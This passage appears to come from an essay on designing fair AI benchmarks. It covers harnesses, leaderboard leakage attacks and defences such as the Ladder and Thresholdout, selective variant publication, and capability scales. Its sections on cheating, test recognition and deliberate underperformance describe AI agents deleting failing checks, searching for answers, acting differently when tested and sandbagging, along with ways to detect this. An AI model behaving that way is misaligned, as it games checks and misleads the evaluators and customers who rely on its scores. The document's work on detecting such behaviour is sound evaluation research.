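The foundation now publishes both scores. The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to write down whatever it wants to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage this. The adapter score is closer to the performance a customer gets. It is also fairer to compare with human results in one respect, because the human testers could remember their own thinking from one move to the next. The testers had no notepad, however, so neither harness reproduces their conditions exactly. With the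 adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

The designer of a machine intelligence quotient can treat the choice of harness like the choice of weights for different abilities, and name a leader only if the same model leads under every defensible choice. In December no model did. Changing one setting at a time would also show which settings cause the difference in scores. OpenAI's combined change and the foundation's comparison of two harnesses can't show this.

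### Cheating during the test

Even under fixed conditions, a system can make its score inaccurate by cheating. An agent that has to repair a program may delete the check that the program fails, or search the computer for the answer. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates ranging from 0.8 percent for one model to 62.8 percent for another. The rates would differ on another test, because they depend on how many opportunities to cheat the tasks offer. But with such large differences between models, undetected cheating is likely to distort a ranking.

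Suppose a system cheats only on tasks it cannot solve. Its reported score is then

reported score = p + (1 − p) × c × (1 − d)

Here p is the share of tasks a system solves honestly, c is the share of the remaining tasks on which it cheats successfully, and d is the share of this cheating that the examiner catches and marks as failure. A system that honestly solves 60 percent of the tasks and cheats successfully on half of the rest scores 80 percent if nobody checks, which ranks it above an honest system that solves 70 percent. If the examiner catches 90 percent of the cheating, the cheating system's score falls to 62 percent, below the honest system's.

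Removing the affected tasks does not correct the score. If the system cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 80, removing the 20 gives it 75 percent, which still beats the honest system. Counting the 20 as failures gives the correct 60 percent here, but it would understate the ability of a system that cheated on tasks it could have solved. The examiner can close the loophole and run those tasks again, and should publish the cheating rate either way because customers will want to know it.

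Restricting what a system can do is the simplest protection against cheating. A model with a code interpreter and internet access has many more ways to cheat than one that can only press the keys of a game. ARC Prize therefore leaves tools off unless a test's published configuration says otherwise. It rules out web search in particular, which could leak the hidden tasks. It also publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs so that outsiders can look for moves the examiner missed. However, a restricted test reveals less about work in which tools matter.

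### Test recognition and deliberate underperformance

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Gemini 3 Deep Think gave the digits in ARC puzzles their usual colours, apparently because it recognised the format. This does no harm if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. If it works more carefully or avoids shortcuts only during tests, the score doesn't reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

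An examiner can check whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test by presenting the same tasks in two forms. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of programming problems written in the style of a benchmark, but 65 percent when the same problems are written as messages from a colleague. Some of the 15-point gap may arise because a chatty message can be harder to interpret, so the examiner should also give both forms to people, or to models that show no sign of recognising tests. Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, since the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

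Reading a model's reasoning can help, but the model may not write down everything that influences it, and examiners can't always see what it writes. In ARC Prize's default tests, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning, so the foundation based its analysis on separate runs with a setup that drew out explanations. It sensibly left those runs out of the official score, because having to explain itself may change how a model plays.

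Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. A system might hold back because of its training or instructions, and some developers may want a low score. Underperformance is easy to spot when the score is far below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing yields about 25 correct answers, and 10 or fewer less than once in 5,000 attempts. A system that scores 10 has almost certainly identified many of the right answers and avoided them. But a system that aims for 40 when it could get 80 looks like an ordinary weak system.

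Other checks compare the system with itself. The examiner can give it more time, a different harness or a little extra training on similar tasks, and see whether its score rises far more than comparable systems' scores do. Such a rise shows that the first score was too low, but not why. Sol's score almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and deliberate underperformance isn't needed to explain the change. Someone looking for deliberate underperformance would also find Astra's poor result at low effort suspicious, although there is no other evidence of intent. The examiner should rule out causes such as settings and effort level before concluding that a system underperformed on purpose.

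A high score is therefore clearer evidence that a system has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a system solves new tasks without cheating, it has the ability to solve them under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the harness may have interfered, or it may not have tried.

### What a test report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge which other scores are comparable. A report should cover at least these points:

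- The exact version of the model, the date of the run and any later corrections. TNW relays a finding by Fortune that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication. One of them, a hallucination rate, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI suggested that developers should always say what changed.
- The set of tasks, and how its difficulty compares with that of related sets. ARC Prize describes the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy, which contradicts its own paper and doesn't fit Sol's scores of 13.3 and 7.8 percent.
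- The harness, preferably as published code, with what the model could remember, what happened when the conversation grew too long, and which tasks the builders used while developing it.
- The tools the model had, and its instructions. According to OpenAI, models playing ARC-AGI-3 do not know how the test scores them. This matters because a player who doesn't know that actions count has less reason to save them.
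- Any experience the system brought from earlier attempts. Agno, a software company, reported 100 percent on the public games, and disclosed that in those runs the agent reused what it had learned in previous ones. One model even started with another model's knowledge.
- Every effort level the examiner tried, with a reason for each omission.
- The spending limit and the actual cost. ARC Prize sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet all twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more.
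- The number of runs, and whether the published score is their average, their best or the only one.
- How the examiner looked for cheating, test recognition and deliberate underperformance, whether the model's reasoning was readable, how many cases turned up and how they affected the score.

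## Holding tasks back and limiting what scores reveal

A held-out set stops developers from training a system on the answers. But they can still train it on similar tasks, as they did with the ARC-AGI puzzles, and can learn about the hidden answers from the scores. Although a single score reveals very little, developers who see a hundred scores on the same tasks can learn enough to raise the next one by ten points without improving the system.

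### How scores leak a hidden test

If someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 100 lists of random guesses and receives a score for each, the scores will scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1/(2√1000), or 1.58 percentage points. The average distance from the middle of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the scores will differ from 50 percent by an average of 1.26 points.

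A list of answers that scores 48.74 percent is as useful as one that scores 51.26 percent, because reversing every answer turns the first score into the second. Once the person has reversed every list that scored below 50 percent, each of the 100 lists is right on about 51.26 percent of the questions.

The last step is a majority vote on each question. On average 51.26 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong if fewer than 50 votes are right. That threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations below the average, and a bell curve has 60 percent of its area above such a point. The combined list therefore scores about 60 percent, although on any question outside the test it would do no better than a coin. For k lists and n questions, as long as the gain is small,

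score ≈ 1/2 + √(k/n) / π

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse a version of this attack that discards the losing lists instead of reversing them, and prove that its error also grows with √(k/n). They simulated it on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

Only the final submission in this attack depends on earlier scores. If the person had fixed all the lists in advance and reported the best, the error would have grown much more slowly, in proportion to √(log k / n). The table shows both cases for 1,000 questions, with the person's real ability at 50 percent throughout.

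| Random lists | Best list, all chosen in advance | Majority vote after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

With exact scores and 1,001 submissions, the person can use an even simpler method, changing one answer at a time and learning from each new score whether the changed answer was right.

A developer could run the attack without seeing the questions by having the model compute each answer from the text of the question and a number that changes with every submission. Few developers would do this on purpose, but honest tuning has a similar effect. A team that tries 100 small changes and keeps those that raised the score will keep some that help only on these questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the usual guarantee for a hidden test no longer holds once a team changes its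 model in response to an earlier score.

Yes-or-no questions leak the most information through scores. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that after k scores on n tasks with m answer options each, the error is at most about √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. Tasks with many possible answers are therefore safer, but they do not protect against picking the best-scoring of many entries. By 2024, entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the first ARC-AGI version, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The voting attack would have failed on these tasks because random grids would have scored zero. But a score near 50 percent on 100 tasks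 has a standard error of 5 points, so the luckiest of 100 equally good, unrelated entries would look about 12 points better than it was.

### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the examiner reports a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the examiner rounds to the nearest 2. A developer's first system gets 61.3 percent, and the examiner reports 62. The second gets 62.9, which is less than 2 points above 62, so the examiner reports 62 again. The third gets 64.7, and the examiner reports 64.

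The developer can't tell from the second report whether the system got slightly better or much worse. With a margin of 2 points, the reported best can also rise at most 50 times, however many systems the developer submits. The developer therefore sees only a limited number of possible histories, and the proof bounds the error by counting them. With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best is at most on the order of

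(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

so it grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, it rules out only errors above about 33 points, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that threshold to 7 points takes 100,000 questions.

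In the simulated attack, the Ladder did far better than the inequality guarantees. Its error stayed within what chance would produce if all the lists had been fixed in advance. The attacker learns only from lists that set a new record, and records soon become rare. Even without a margin, only about five of 100 random lists set a record. Blum and Hardt used a version here that calculates its own margin, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new system and the old best. If two systems of similar strength disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points.

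They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The Ladder hardly changed the ranking, with only a few swaps in the top ten. Since little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking, but not that it can correct one distorted by overfitting.

The rule also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a participant has ten accounts, the test must be roughly ten times as long. Large AI developers have subsidiaries, partners and customers who could submit on their behalf. The rule's other drawback is that honest developers never learn about a real improvement of half a point.

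### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, allow more feedback, but the developer needs a set of practice tasks from the same source as the hidden ones. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The examiner scores the system on both the practice tasks and the hidden tasks.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 3 points, the examiner reports the practice score. The developer learns only that the gap is small.
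3. If they differ by more, the examiner reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the examiner stops answering.

The examiner also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer can't find the hidden score by gradually approaching it. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that swapping one hidden task for another would barely change the probability of any report. A developer therefore can't use the reports to detect individual tasks and fit a system to them.

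Suppose a system gets 84 percent on the practice tasks and 83 on the hidden ones. The examiner reports 84, and the budget stays the same. Another system, trained on the practice tasks, gets 99 percent on them and 80 on the hidden ones. The examiner reports something like 80.1 and deducts one from the budget.

The number of hidden tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, provided that the number of times a system overfits the practice set stays below roughly the square of the number of hidden tasks. But the constants are enormous. To guarantee that 100 reports stay within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 55 million hidden tasks. Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones, and a much smaller test may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

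The practice tasks are a bigger obstacle for an AI test. Developers will train on them, which opens a gap between practice and hidden scores and uses up the budget. If the practice and hidden tasks are similar enough for the method to work, developers can also use the practice tasks as models for generating lookalikes of the hidden ones, which is why the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones. The Ladder needs no practice tasks, so it suits a machine intelligence quotient better.

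### How much damage reuse has done

Researchers have looked for the effects of repeated scoring and found surprisingly little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had been tuning their models on for almost a decade. The 10,000 new images came from the same website and period as the originals, and the labellers were given the same instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best fell from 83 to 72 percent.

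If the models had adapted to the old images, the newest ones should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, the ranking stayed nearly the same and better models lost slightly less. The new scores followed the old ones closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that scored 70 and 80 percent on the old images would score about 57.5 and 68.6 percent on the new ones, widening the gap from 10 points to about 11. Recht and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found an even steeper line, with a slope of 1.69. They attribute the lower scores to the new images being slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, models scored almost the same as on the original images.

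Kaggle contests provide a more direct test. During a contest, entrants see their scores and a public ranking based on one part of the hidden data, and Kaggle decides the final ranking on another part. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) notes that someone could lead the public ranking for a month and still finish last.

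Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who respond only when their latest system scores well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. This may not hold for an AI developer that automates its tuning and reacts to every tenth of a point. Many tests for language models are also much smaller than ImageNet, and contamination can distort their scores. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) accept the reassuring findings about reuse but consider leaked tasks the most important problem in testing generative AI.

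### Publishing only the best variant

Developers can benefit from luck, without any tuning, by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score, as on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private tests by academic labs. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

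If k variants are equally good and each score has the same chance error, the best score exceeds the true value by an average of

gain = c × standard error

where c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. To see the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11 if these are 95 percent intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 21 points. When the researchers submitted two different versions of another model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

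The paper also simulates the gain but gives inconsistent figures, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. The leaderboard's operators, who now call the site Arena, objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. They estimate that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes come in. They also pointed out that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

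The operators' estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes, the chance error in a model's win rate is about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 leaderboard points, so the standard error is about 6 points and picking the best of fifty scores gains about 14. The margins in the experiment with identical copies are what chance would produce with only about 1,000 votes, so much of the disagreement comes from how many votes each score is based on. The remark about overlapping intervals is correct but does not support the operators' case, because a developer who picks the best score is exploiting chance differences.

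Private testing can also help a developer find a better model, as the operators argue. Suppose the true quality of 27 variants has a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top variant will score about 32 points above the average, and about 28 of those points will reflect higher true quality. But quality here means only how much Arena's voters like a model, and a rival that tests one variant doesn't get that gain.

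The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it skipped over a point the paper had made. The rule still lets a developer look at all the scores and then release the model that scored highest.

Arena has since changed its rules, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private variants and sends the results only to the developer. But if a developer releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants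 a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

Fresh votes are the right remedy, but they work best if the operator discards the old ones. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 selected ones would reduce an 11-point gain from selection to about 7 points. A score based only on fresh votes would contain none of that gain.

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if neither developer had picked the best of several variants.

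The first-placed model had one of the three significant leads. Chance would produce a lead that large about once in 220 comparisons. With 11 hidden variants, the probability rises to at most 5 percent, the usual threshold for significance, and with 27 it could be as high as 12 percent. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true probability is lower, but an outsider can't tell by how much. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants have the same effect as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They recommend that operators ask developers for the number of candidates they had and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores.

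### Who holds the tasks

Selection only matters while the tasks are hidden, and running a test can expose them. If a company offers its model only over the internet, the examiner has to send every task to the company's computers. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, would treat the test as leaked from then on. The ARC Prize Foundation is less strict and calls such tasks semi-private. A contract can forbid the company from keeping the tasks, but the examiner is unlikely to notice a breach.

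Arena shows how much material a developer can collect. Singh and colleagues report that a company running its own model receives every prompt users send to that model, and that adding private variants brings in more. When they went from one variant to three, their share of the collected prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They then fine-tuned a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over to votes by people. The result is still good evidence that logged prompts can serve as lookalikes.

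The examiner can keep the tasks from the developer by running the model on its own computers, as Kaggle does with contest entries. The developer then has to trust the examiner with the model, and few companies will hand over their best one. A third party that both trust could hold the tasks and the model, but it would need strong security and its own source of income.

Test answers can also leak by accident, even when organisers are careful to keep them secret. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest to detect artificial alien signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could work out the labels from the timestamps. The artificial signals also had a different numerical precision from the background, so entrants could identify them that way too. In an earthquake contest, some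 teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data and included a graph of it.

A test's funding can also undermine efforts to keep its tasks from developers. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with around 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement.

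No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured a score of about 10 percent. That version used less computing power and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't prove that the original was inflated. But outsiders could not check the original score, and competitors did not have the same access. An examiner that takes money from a developer should say so at the start and give the developer no tasks that its competitors don't get.

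Replacing the tasks regularly reduces the need for trust. LiveBench, launched in 2024, draws its questions from recent contests, papers, news articles and datasets, and grades them against fixed answers. It aims to replace the whole set about every six months, so a leaked question is soon of little use. Training on similar questions remains a problem, and private test sets do not seem to have slowed saturation. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could, but scores on their new test set still shifted by 11 points. Examiners should therefore run old and new tasks side by side for a while.

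### A worked submission policy

The following policy is for a test that scores each task as right or wrong and compares perhaps ten developers. It combines Kaggle's two sets with the Ladder and regularly renews the tasks.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test size | 2,000 hidden tasks with many possible answers, half for feedback and half for the final score |
| Attempts | Per quarter, ten on the feedback half and one on the final half; subsidiaries and partners count as the same developer |
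| Feedback scores | A new score only if it beats the old best by 2 points, rounded to the nearest 2 |
| Final scores | Rounded to whole points and always published, for a system that the developer names before the run |
| Replacement | 1,000 new tasks a quarter, which become the final half; the old final half becomes the feedback half, and the examiner publishes the old feedback half |

Ten attempts on 1,000 tasks reveal little about the answers. Even if the questions were yes-or-no and the scores were exact, the voting attack would gain only about 3 points. Five developers who pooled their scores could gain about 7. The 2-point margin and the larger choice of answers reduce both figures. If two equally good systems disagree on 200 tasks, the second has about a one in thirteen chance of beating the first by more than the margin through luck.

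A lucky feedback score doesn't affect the ranking, because nobody has yet received a score on the tasks in the final half. For a system that gets half of these tasks right, the standard error is 1.6 points, so reporting decimals would add no useful information. The developer can't withdraw a bad result, but can enter again on new tasks three months later. All final runs should take place in the same week, so that nobody has time to pass the tasks on. A model released just after that week therefore has to wait almost three months for its score.

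Writing 4,000 tasks a year is by far the largest expense. An examiner who can afford only a quarter of that could keep the same rules with two halves of 250 tasks. This would double both the standard error, to 3.2 points, and the possible gain from the voting attack.

The final tasks pass through the developers' own computers, so by the time they become the feedback half, a dishonest developer may have trained on them. Memorised answers will raise its feedback scores but not its final score, which uses new tasks. The examiner can look for this by comparing scores on the two halves. If most systems score about 3 points lower on the new tasks and one scores 15 points lower, that system's developer has probably trained on the old ones. The comparison won't detect a developer that used the old tasks to generate good lookalikes, because its system would do well on both halves.

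## Building a scale that does not run out

If an examiner replaces 1,000 tasks every quarter, a score of 60 percent this quarter may not mean the same as 60 percent last quarter. The tasks also have to get harder over the years, or the best systems will solve nearly all of them. To keep scores comparable, the examiner needs a scale that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it was given.

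### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, they speak of stagnation, because a new kind of model may still spread them out. They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1:

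index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, n is the number of items, and SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

When calculating the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of the usual n because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. Suppose the five leading systems score between 89 and 92 percent on 1,000 items. Dividing by √n treats these as about 32 items, so the standard error is 7.4 points and the index is 0.85, which means high saturation. Dividing by n gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an index of 0.005, in the lowest of the study's five categories. When the researchers made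 this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

Neither result quite fits the example. A test of 1,000 items is much more precise than one of 32, but the index uses the gap between the best and worst of five systems, which is partly luck. If five equally good systems scored around 90 percent with independent chance errors, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 2.2 points on average, and by 3 points or more about one time in seven. The benchmark in the example probably still separates the leaders a little, but not reliably.

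The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not check whether scores are near the maximum possible. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues tested six common beliefs about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests | No meaningful difference from private ones |
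| English-only tests | Higher rate than multilingual tests, but they were also older, at 49 months on average against 33 |
| Tests not written by people | Expert-written tests did better than others of similar age; synthetic tests also did well, but were recent |
| Tests with fixed answer options | No meaningful difference from open answers |
| Older and widely used tests | Somewhat higher for older tests; no clear effect of citations once age is taken into account |
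| Tests built from templates | No significant difference |

The first result is weak evidence against private tests, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if only 20 percent of private tests saturated, well under half the overall rate, a sample of four would include two or more saturated tests almost one time in five. The study does show that private tests can still saturate, which fits what happened to the private ARC-AGI puzzles.

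The effect of age is also modest. About 43 percent of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a trend that was not statistically significant by itself. In a joint analysis of all the factors, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. But the link with the number of items comes partly from the index's formula. With the same five scores, a test of 10,000 items would have an index of 0.59 instead of 0.85.

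Saturation is not a failure if the test was valid and the systems have mastered the task. The examiner then needs harder tasks and a way to put them on the same scale as the old ones.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system solves a task is

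P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its slope, which describes how sharply the task separates weaker systems from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. The following example has two systems and three tasks.

| Task | Difficulty b | Slope a | System with θ = 1 | System with θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
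| Easy | −1 | 1 | 88% | 98% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 2% | 50% |

The two systems differ by 48 points on the hard task but hardly at all on the easy one. In practice the examiner knows only which tasks each system solved, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain these results. A system that solves many hard tasks but fails easy ones does not match the curve. Its developer may have trained it on the hard tasks, or it may have an unusual profile.

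The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. The examiner has to fix both by convention, as the publishers of IQ tests do by setting the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to 15.

### Linking new tests to old ones

The same formula works for whole tests if P stands for the expected score. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. System A scores 73 percent on it and system B scores 88 percent, so their abilities are about 1 and 2. On a new test, A scores 12 percent and B scores 27 percent. Only a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1 fit both results. A third system takes only the new test and scores 50 percent, so its ability is 3. The examiner can now compare this system with A and B and predict that it would score 95 percent on the old test.

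A and B link the tests. With only one, the examiner could not have worked out both the difficulty and the slope of the new test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to published benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps connected them all. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

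Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range of plausible values for each model and reports the mean with a 90 percent interval. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

A value such as 142 is meaningful only in comparison with other values. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI considers the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity depends on the S-shaped curve chosen to fit the scores. Another S-shaped curve might fit them about as well and space the models differently.

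The slopes help a designer predict how long a benchmark will last. The components WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. At that pace, the leading model would cover this range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in 11 months on ARC-AGI. A test with a wide spread of task difficulties has a shallow slope, so it lasts longer but is less precise at any one level.

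The index has no maximum, but it can still fail to rate a very strong system. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, so a system that scored above 90 percent on all but three benchmarks would get no index value until someone added harder ones.

### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues use a single number for simplicity, though they accept that it cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Claude models also stood out in the factor analysis of benchmark scores.

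*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four scores, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Models had surpassed every group of human test takers on the scientific axis, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. A single index would have hidden this difference. However, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, so the data do not fully determine the axes.

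Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general scale and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in one area. A model might have a general value of 155 but perform in mathematics like a typical model at 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these values to compare long-term progress between areas.

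### Errors along the chain

Each link between an old test and a new one adds some error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined error over nine links has a standard deviation of 2 × √9 = 6 points. Bias grows faster with the number of links. If each link is off by 1 point in the same direction, the total error after nine links is 9 points.

Contamination can produce such a bias. Suppose the leading systems would score 80 percent on an old test with a slope of 0.1, but score 88 percent because tasks have leaked. The examiner then overestimates their ability by about 6 points on the scale. When these systems are used to link a new test to the scale, the examiner also sets its difficulty about 6 points too high. The new test then overestimates every later system by the same amount, even if none of its own tasks have leaked. Combining many benchmarks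 into one index reduces the effect of a single leak, but not of leaks that affect most of the old benchmarks.

New benchmarks can introduce a similar bias while they are still too hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models score well on those benchmarks and the curve is nearly flat near zero.

The clearest evidence of how much links matter comes from economics. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) needed a capability scale to measure how fast AI was getting cheaper at constant quality. The scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, ten of which link models from before and after July 2024. Zhu could test nine of these ten, and in six of them, models with the same estimated ability but different release years tended to score differently, which contamination could explain.

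Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to cut the estimated annual fall in prices from 59 percent to 32 percent. The estimate changed less, and the change could have been due to chance, under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance. Zhu concludes that two scales can rank models the same way but put different distances between them.

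A rank correlation of 0.998 among 496 models still corresponds to a typical shift of about nine places. The leading models probably moved less, because they have more scores, but a buyer choosing between the first- and third-ranked models cannot rely on the correlation alone.

Two scales cannot be compared if they overlap too little. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe a version of the index that Anthropic built for its own use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect these benchmarks with the public data, so a value on Anthropic's scale does not correspond to the same value on Epoch AI's.

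Developers can also raise a model's index by training it for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The effect is largest for models with few scores. Suppose a model has scores on four equally informative benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, and training raises one score from 50 to 75 percent. The ability estimated from that benchmark rises by 11 points, so the index rises by roughly 3 points, as much as the best models gain in two to three months. An examiner can limit this effect by requiring more benchmarks and choosing which ones a model takes.

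### Scoring by margin over a human solution

Some tasks have no perfect answer, so a score on them can in principle keep rising. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 48 such tasks for *FrontierCS 2*, nearly all from published computer science research. They take the code released with a paper, delete the part that contains the paper's contribution, and ask an AI agent to write a better replacement. The agent has five hours and can submit attempts for a provisional score. At the end it picks one attempt, which the examiner compares with the original code, partly on cases the agent has never seen.

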